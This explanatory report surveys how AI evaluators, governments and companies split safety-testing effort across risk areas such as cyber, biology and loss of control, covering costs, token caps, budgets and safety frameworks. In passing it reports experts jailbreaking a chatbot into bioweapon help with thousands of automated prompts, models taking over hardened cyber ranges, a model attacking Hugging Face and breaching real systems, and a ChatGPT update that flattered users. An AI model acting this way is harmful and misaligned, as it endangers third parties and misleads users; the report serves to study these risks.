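# Dividing AI safety testing among risk areas as capabilities change

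## What is being divided, and why can evaluators not test everything?

Companies that develop advanced AI, several governments and a few independent groups test new models to find out whether they could help cause serious harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, a US non-profit research organisation, test models from many companies. The results of all these tests inform decisions about whether a company releases a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs.

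An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. Evaluators organise the work by risk area, a category of possible harm with its own tests and specialists. AISI sorts its published work under labels such as cyber, chem-bio (chemistry and biology) and human influence. An organisation divides its effort among its risk areas, including staff time, money, computing power and days of access to a model.

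Risk areas need different tests because harm comes about differently in each. This point is central to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a simulated network can come close to a real one. Making a pathogen also takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. An evaluator can therefore learn little about the risk from a model's impressive answer without knowing who would use it and what that person still lacks.

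### Four kinds of evaluation

The quickest kind of test is an automated question set, in which a program gives a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers. On one set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists within their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Such a score measures what the model knows, but not what someone could do with that knowledge.

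An agent task gives the model a goal, a computer and some tools, and lets it work alone, often for hours. In cybersecurity, small tasks are puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. Larger tasks use ranges, which simulate whole company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the institute's hardest range, a well-secured network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of it in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models did their own security research and built or repaired the tools they used. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Still, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would take control of the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's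 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model's safeguards to see what they can get the model to do. A New York Times report in The Indian Express describes four experts at AISI asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused at first, but complied after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts.

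In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to AI and another group only the internet, then compare what the two groups can do. Safety researchers use "uplift" to mean an increase in human capability that comes from AI access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

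The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory shows why the caution is sensible. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without large language models. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants tried tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

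By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a computer-only comparison that allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems, found substantial uplift. So models of that period beat experts on questions and helped novices with computer-based tasks, but did not clearly affect whether participants finished the laboratory work. An evaluator who had only the cheaper tests would have seen more cause for alarm than one who had the expensive laboratory trial. METR adds that the trial may understate the danger because many participants were slow to learn to use the models well.

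### The cost of building a test and the cost of running it

Published cost data is incomplete. The fullest collection of running costs is *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) from Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data.

| Kind | Building | Running | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | About $0.4 million for the virology set; $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology set | $85 to $10,926 per model for a large general set in 2022 | METR; Hugging Face |
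| Agent task | Five months for AISI's Zero Energy range | $168 for a median GPT-6.2 Astra run on that range; about $40,000 for nine models on nine public benchmarks | Engadget; Hugging Face |
| Expert red-teaming | Custom attack software | About six hours to get hacking tips from one new ChatGPT model | The Indian Express |
| Uplift study | $1.9 million in all; four people for over a year | Eight weeks of sessions; little extra for each further AI model | METR; Hong and colleagues |

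AISI needed five months, help from the American security company SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre to build the Zero Energy range, but a model then solved it for the price of a hotel room. The range still separates weaker models from stronger ones, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but it no longer shows the upper limit of what the strongest models can do.

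Tests often wear out in this way, so building them is a recurring expense. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its best-known measure took people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones. By May 2026, the newest models almost always succeeded at the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. In early 2025, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy expected to spend between $200,000 and $5 million per project on better tests and research on testing.

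The cost of running tests can be cut much more for some tests than for others. Researchers can cut the computing cost of some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences between models. For agent tasks, Hugging Face reports that the best published saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a reliable result requires repeated attempts. Making eight attempts instead of one would raise the cost of the $40,000 exercise in the table to about $320,000.

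A shortage of people often limits testing more than a shortage of money. METR's account of the laboratory trial puts the shortage of talent, especially of people who can run a complicated study, ahead of cost. AISI pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, The Indian Express reports. Work involving secret knowledge of weapons or attacks also requires security clearances, which narrows the pool further. People also have to read the results, and the record of an agent at work often runs to dozens of pages. In one exercise AISI analysed 6,390 such records, looking for refusals and broken tools that would have spoiled the scores.

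Time with the model is even scarcer. According to METR, companies typically leave days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, during which four new frontier models (the most capable of their day) came out. Outside evaluators also depend on companies for access, and Open Philanthropy expected tighter security to make that access harder to get.

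### Why running costs rise

Models read and write text in small fragments called tokens, and computing cost grows with the number of tokens. Evaluators normally cap the tokens an agent may use on a task. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them.

That changed with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each such gain took about twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

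McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, or standard test sets: two in software engineering and one each in mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether a submitted answer was right and five without. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million, and a model could revise its answer and submit again. They also included earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

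The gains depended heavily on the subject. In mathematics, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points. Scores on the expert-knowledge questions rose about as much between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The medical benchmark score rose 0.3 points, even though the token allowance grew several hundredfold. Scores on one of the software benchmarks also rose 0.3 points, but its usual limit was already about 16 million tokens. On the cyber puzzles, all ten models that AISI had tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. The cyber result, which is based on 71 tasks, is more reliable than the mathematics result, which is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

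AISI's *More compute, more capability* turned these results into a measure of difficulty. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models appeared able to reliably finish cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. A cap of 50 million raised the estimate to about 14 hours. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for serious attacks. It also understates recent progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Across the past year's models, measured progress was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

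Testing a model on short tasks is still fairly cheap. AISI's average run in the March study cost around $10, so five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Long tasks cost much more. AISI estimates that a single attempt at work that takes a person a week uses billions of tokens, and each billion costs about $2,300 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

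The difference between subjects matters as much to the division of effort as the rise does. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in code, cyber and mathematics. If so, a cyber team can get a better answer by using more tokens, while a biology team may need more people and laboratory time. The point about biology is a guess, because the medical benchmark covers health conversations, not weapons.

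### Three decisions

Planning this work involves three decisions that are easy to confuse. An organisation sets a total budget for evaluation, splits it among risk areas, and then splits each area's share between easy and hard tests and between old and new models. The split among areas is the main difficulty in keeping up with changing risks, but the split within an area affects how much its share can accomplish.

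Suppose a cyber team raises its cap on each attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so that an attempt can use twenty times as much computing power. Unless the team's share of testing resources grows, it has to drop tasks, repeats or models. It might stop testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and which AISI found to be four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber. That would save effort, but the team would not know what criminals can run on their own machines.

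Evaluators can ease some of the pressure by managing their tests better. On one web-browsing benchmark in Hugging Face's collection, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps repeating a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* gives the statistical method behind the tool, as an alternative to running every item the same number of times. Both help an organisation make better use of the resources it has given to a risk area, but they don't help it decide how much to give cyber relative to biology.

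METR's proposal for biology also divides testing within a single risk area. Every release would get quick question sets, and in-depth trials perhaps twice a year would check whether the quick tests are still informative. This works only where a company can tighten safeguards after release. If the company has published the model for download, a worrying trial result six months later would come too late for it to do so.

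### Shares and thresholds

A fixed share is a part of the budget that an organisation promises to a risk area in advance and leaves unchanged for the whole budget period. Such promises are useful because a team that needs more than a year to prepare a laboratory trial cannot plan around money that may go to another area next month.

Capabilities also change during the budget period. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Open Philanthropy calls these promises if-then commitments, and they depend on somebody noticing that the condition has been met. The detection lag is the time between a model crossing a threshold and tests showing that it has.

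A lag can come from a token cap that is too low. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that the test with the lower cap would miss. A lag can also come from a slow method. The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. If those models had given novices dangerous help, the public evidence would have appeared about six months after the trial ended. Where a risk area has no working test, the lag lasts until someone builds one or the harm appears.

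In cyber, for example, much can change in the meantime. In April 2026 AISI reported that, for the first time, a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By 1 December two models had beaten the hardened network. An organisation that fixed its shares in January would still have been dividing its effort the same way after both results. Can shares set in advance keep pace when a capability changes that much within a single budget year?

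## How do governments divide their testing effort among AI risks?

Governments publish little about how they divide their testing effort among AI risks, which makes it hard to judge whether shares set in advance keep up with changing capabilities. The UK's AISI publishes its total budget and a list of risks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a line in the federal budget and a list of duties. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, set budgets for individual risks in 2025, when it sought contractors to help it test models.

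### How AISI chooses its risks

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On its website, it reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public supercomputers and over £15 million for grants. Only part of this funding pays for evaluation, because AISI also researches ways to make models safer, advises policymakers and funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one of its grant programmes, which offers £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 for work such as preventing misuse.

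According to *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse. It also considers whether a government-backed research organisation is the right one to work on the solutions. These criteria help AISI decide which risks to work on, but not how much effort to give each one. They have no weights and don't account for what another month of testing would reveal, so two risks could meet every criterion even if one needs forty people and the other needs four.

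The current list has six domains:

- **Cyber misuse:** people using AI to carry out or support attacks on computer systems.
- **Dual-use science:** people misusing AI that is highly capable at scientific work.
- **Criminal misuse:** people using AI for a range of other crimes, such as fraud.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI escaping control, or doing harm without meaningful human oversight.
- **Societal resilience:** risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society.
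- **Human influence:** AI manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

Two further teams serve all six. One works on the science of evaluation, and the other tries to get the best possible performance from the models being tested. Any split of AISI's budget by risk area would therefore depend on how this shared work is counted.

AISI says the list may change as it gathers views from government, society and the national security community on how severe and common new risks are. It also says it has adjusted its programme to fit government and international priorities, so a change in the list is not always a response to new evidence about AI.

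The clearest changes so far have been towards security and crime. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's post *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* introduces its work on criminal misuse. It advertises for someone to lead that work, and for a scientist and an engineer to build tests for AI agents and for models that produce sound, images and video. AISI planned to study which stages of a crime AI could make easier, analyse anonymised records of how people use models, and have crime specialists act as offenders.

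The first tests in the new area were much simpler than those in cyber, where AISI already had more than 80 automated evaluations and specialists who probed the models by hand. With government partners, AISI wrote a set of requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a larger set, and ran them on several models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measured whether a model would comply with a single written request, but not whether the answer would make a criminal more successful. AISI planned longer studies with human participants to test that. A risk area added late may need a lot of test development before its results are as informative as those of older areas.

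Work on child sexual abuse material is at an even earlier stage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists it outside the six domains, as an emerging area where it is exploring ways to help. Its concern covers both company-run and openly available models. AISI has not published how many people it moved to this work or to criminal misuse, or which areas they came from.

### New British money for testing and defence

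On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced a large package of AI spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists five items under AI security.

| Item | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Testing AI systems, research on their capabilities and risks, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect biological threats and develop treatments |
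| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |

Only the £120 million for AISI, or 29% of the £415 million total, clearly pays for evaluation, and some of that will go to research and standards. The other £295 million pays for defence. Eastern Eye combines the two cyber items into £130 million for new cyber-defence initiatives, separate from AISI's money. These initiatives will use AI to find and fix weaknesses in British systems, which is different from testing what a new model could do for an attacker.

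According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting emerging threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. These first tasks don't include evaluating AI models, so the lab's name could mislead someone counting money for AI testing. It may evaluate models later, since its broader mission includes understanding biological risks that AI makes possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for using their models. The package gives biosecurity £165 million and cyber defence £130 million, but neither figure shows how AISI divides its own effort between the two areas.

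The Treasury did not say how many years AISI's £120 million covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year to a budget of £66 million, an increase of about 60%. Spent in a single year, it would nearly triple the budget. The Treasury also did not assign any of the money to a particular risk, so AISI can spend it where it sees the greatest need.

The announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about such incidents. The flaws may have made the package more urgent, but a new laboratory with several corporate partners probably took longer than two days to arrange.

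### A small and flat American budget

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its actual funding that year at about $15 million, because CAISI is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even so, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

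CAISI's regular annual funding of $10 million limits which kinds of evaluation it can afford. The $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices would have taken nearly a fifth of that. To run such a trial in one risk area, CAISI would have to give up a great deal of work in others, however it had planned to divide its budget.

CAISI's duties include managing voluntary agreements with AI companies to assess their models, testing foreign models, and in theory coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. This list divides testing by whose models are tested, so it shows little about how CAISI weighs one kind of harm against another. Its contracts give some indication. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, reports that CAISI hired it to develop biological evaluations, but does not give the contract's value.

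Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. That is twice its regular funding but only a third more than it has this year with the loan. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill, believes CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. He argues that its work becomes more important as models improve, citing OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI needs resources to recruit experts who could earn much more in industry.

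The $20 million figure comes more from procedure than from an estimate of the work. Transformer reports that a House rule caps bills of this kind at an amount set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. Obernolte proposed raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, and accepted that nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The case for $100 million therefore rests on a judgement that the present budget is far too small, without a costed plan for the tests the extra money would fund.

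After a bill authorises money, Congress still has to provide it through a separate spending law. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the spending bill for that year, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November.

### Why published work is a poor guide to spending

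AISI and CAISI publish totals but don't break them down by risk area. Britain publishes individual contracts, but they cover very little of the budget. Contracts Finder (2026), the UK government's contracts website, shows that AISI offered £348,959 for six months of work on the risks of bringing advanced AI into critical national infrastructure. In October 2025 the government paid SaferAI, a French non-profit, £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods, according to Find Tender's *Justification* (2025). Together these two contracts come to about 0.6% of one year's funding. Salaries and computing power probably account for far more, and contract notices don't show how AISI assigns its own staff.

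Counting evaluations or publications is a poor way to measure effort because it gives a puzzle that takes little work the same weight as a long laboratory trial. The agenda mentions more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, but these counts don't show how much effort went into each area.

Secrecy makes publication counts even less reliable. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and aims because its work is too sensitive, and its agenda leaves out the details of dual-use science. Measuring effort by the length of each section of the agenda would therefore suggest that the institute does almost no work on biology and chemistry. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. If CAISI publishes fewer results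 on a risk after that date, it may still be testing just as much as before.

### The European Commission's fixed shares

The European Commission's tender is the clearest published case of a government dividing its testing effort into fixed shares. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. In 2025 it sought contractors to provide technical help. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund, funded the tender, and bids were due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

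The Commission divided the work into six lots, or separate contracts that different organisations could win. Five cover particular risks and the sixth pays for shared software. SamuelK (2025) gave the value of each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. SamuelK works in EU procurement support and wanted more AI safety organisations to apply.

| Lot | Reported value | Share of all six lots | Share of the five risk lots |
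|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | €2.00m | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Loss of control | €1.80m | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Sociotechnical | €1.20m | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Agent-testing interface | €1.08m | 11.9% | – |
| Total | €9.08m | 100% | 100% |

The five risk shares are fairly even, each within €400,000 of the €1.6 million that an equal split would have given. But the shares depend on how the Commission drew its categories. It put four kinds of weapon into one CBRN lot and gave manipulation a lot of its own. Its sociotechnical lot covers harms such as bias, discrimination and threats to free speech, which have no separate domain on AISI's list. AISI has a domain for crime, which is not one of the Commission's lots.

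Sources disagree about the total. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave €9,080,000 in spring 2025, before the call opened. SamuelK used the same total in July and cited notice 272332-2025 in the EU's official register of tenders. However, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on a Romanian tender website, dates the call to 10 July and estimates its value at €9,330,000. The lower figure probably comes from an advance notice, and the Commission probably added €250,000 before opening the call.

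The listing does not divide the higher total among the lots, so the table's percentages are best read as the earlier plan. If the whole increase went to one lot, that lot's share would rise by no more than about 2.4 percentage points, enough to put CBRN or loss of control slightly ahead of cyber.

### What the contracts allow the Commission to change

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar tasks for all five risk lots, though their scope varies. Each contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to identify how harm could occur and which thresholds matter. It then builds private tests for the Commission, adds suitable public ones, and writes a standard procedure for assessing and reporting the risk. The Commission can plan most of this work in advance.

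Two other tasks give the AI Office some room to respond to events. Contractors provide regular briefings on new models, incidents, safeguards and techniques for getting more out of a model. They also carry out complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies. If contractors reported that criminals had found a new way to use agents in attacks on hospitals, the AI Office could ask the cyber contractor to test whether other models can be used the same way, without waiting for a new tender.

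This flexibility applies only within a lot. The listed tasks include no way to move money between lots, so unused money for manipulation could not be spent on an urgent need in cyber. The €1.08 million agent-testing interface is a partial exception because it can run tests for several risks, so it stays useful even if the Commission has misjudged which of them will grow. It is likely to help most with risks that agents pose on computers, and much less with questions about laboratory skill.

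The amounts also limit what the Commission can order on demand. FAR.AI leads the CBRN lot for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The lot's reported value works out to €600,000 a year for a group that includes SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors. One trial like the novice laboratory study would use up most of the lot's total funding. The Commission can therefore expect this contract to produce smaller uplift studies or studies done on computers.

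The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a research consultancy working with organisations including the Dutch research institute TNO and Algorithm Audit. Their work started in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. FAR.AI also has a smaller part in the manipulation lot, red-teaming as a subcontractor.

Some of these organisations work for more than one government. SecureBio had already built biological evaluations for CAISI, and SaferAI had reviewed AISI's methods. If qualified specialists are scarce, as METR's account of the talent shortage suggests, a government that suddenly adds money for one risk may compete with other governments for the same people.

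The Commission planned these shares in spring 2025 for contracts that last until late 2028, and cyber capabilities have already advanced considerably since then. It responded in July 2026, when its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promised a call, separate from the existing lots, to establish an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity. This capacity would test models before release, support the AI Office, and serve companies that need outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission also expects it to give early warning of risks in biotechnology and other areas.

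The same plan includes a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where public bodies and infrastructure operators can try out AI for cyber defence. The European Commission keeps this separate from the evaluation of dangerous models because the two require different skills and resources, so the platform would do little to enlarge the cyber share of evaluation. The new evaluation capacity would enlarge that share, but the Commission plans it for 2027. Even if it opened on 1 January 2027, it would start work more than eight months after AISI reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a whole network.

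## How do AI companies decide which risks to test for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety frameworks that list the risks they take most seriously and set capability thresholds for them. The companies don't disclose how much staff time or money each risk area gets, and much of what anyone knows about a new model before its release comes from the company that built it.

The list strongly affects where effort goes. If a risk has a threshold, the company has to find out whether each major new model has reached it. Testing for other risks competes with everything else evaluators could do in the days or weeks before release. A threshold therefore in effect gives a risk area a minimum amount of effort from one budget to the next. None of the three frameworks specifies the size of that minimum.

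### What a threshold obliges a company to do

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow a foreseeable path to severe harm. Google fully assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for safety. To check this, Google looks at general benchmark scores and may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, so it can release some updates without a full assessment.

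Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn that a model may cross a critical level before the next full assessment. It can test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is reducing the safety margin. This is the framework's clearest provision for adding effort when a capability starts improving faster, but it is optional.

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering at least the threats for which it has thresholds. It must also separately analyse any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for chemical and biological weapons, automated research or high-stakes misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

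Earlier versions of the policy were more specific. They called for tests every three months and gave a figure of 1% of computing power for elicitation, the work of getting the best possible performance out of a model. Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024, explaining that the three-month interval had pushed teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and that specific methods go out of date. In its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the delay produced better evaluations. The new rule called for testing after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power, whichever came first.

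This is one of the few published cases of a company trying a numerical rule for testing effort and then dropping it. The 1% figure applied to elicitation, not to any one risk, and companies have their own reasons to prefer looser rules. Still, the complaint about the testing schedule is plausible, because a team that is always running the current tests has little time to build the next ones. Under the current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure the work gets enough resources.

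OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces both definitions.

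OpenAI expected a model to reach the High level in cybersecurity for the first time early in 2026. By August it had preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It ran more evaluations, and *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI thus quickly put extra effort into a risk area that had a threshold, specialists and working tests, and did so before the model's release.

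The framework had prepared OpenAI less well for what came next. In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and stopped many cyber-related research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, but it judged Astra under the 2025 version.

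According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains. The dispute matters because a risk threshold guarantees little if the specialists who test for it have moved elsewhere.

Other companies' frameworks specify even less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies. All 12 include rules for updating the policy, but only nine cover how often to evaluate models and only seven cover elicitation.

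### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI has the most explicit test for deciding which risks to track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It puts risks that might qualify later into research categories, where it works on threat models and tests without committing to thresholds. These risks include long-range autonomy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

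Requiring that a risk be measurable keeps evaluators from promising tests they can't build. But it can also keep a serious risk off the list because nobody has yet paid to develop a good way to measure it, and its absence from the list makes that funding harder to justify. The research categories partly solve this problem, provided that OpenAI funds them.

Anthropic's policy has no such checklist, but the company must state in each risk report how it chose the threats it assessed. Its record of policy changes also includes reasons for some past decisions. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the threshold it had first set for models that can copy themselves and adapt did not call for stronger safeguards, so reaching it would now prompt more tests instead. In the same update it added a threshold for AI research, reasoning that AI which speeds up AI development could outpace the company's ability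 to evaluate other dangers. In 2025 it promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields.

Google decides which risks to test for through continuing research into how its models could cause harm, drawing on its own experts, its internal lists of risks and outside studies. It reviews its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and can then change both the risk areas and the thresholds. Since April 2026 it has also used tracked capability levels for significant but less than severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier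 Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes these lower levels but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Included with chemical and biological |
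| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold | Critical level |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No threshold | Critical level, marked exploratory |
| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| AI evading human control | Research categories | Threshold | Tracked level |

The gap for cyber in Anthropic's column is surprising, given how fast models have improved in that area. Anthropic does test for cyber risks. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. The list of thresholds therefore doesn't include everything the company tests, but Anthropic's policy doesn't oblige it to keep testing for cyber risks.

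### Persuasion and manipulation in 2025

Within six months, two companies made opposite changes to how they treated persuasion as a risk. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion alongside cyber, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The version of 15 April 2025 removed it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI described the changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

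Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new framework's clearer categories and its greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. But Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular use. About two weeks after the change, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, although tests of political persuasion might well have missed that problem.

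By contrast, Google announced a critical level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google had already studied how generative AI manipulates people, and it wanted to turn that research into something it could measure.

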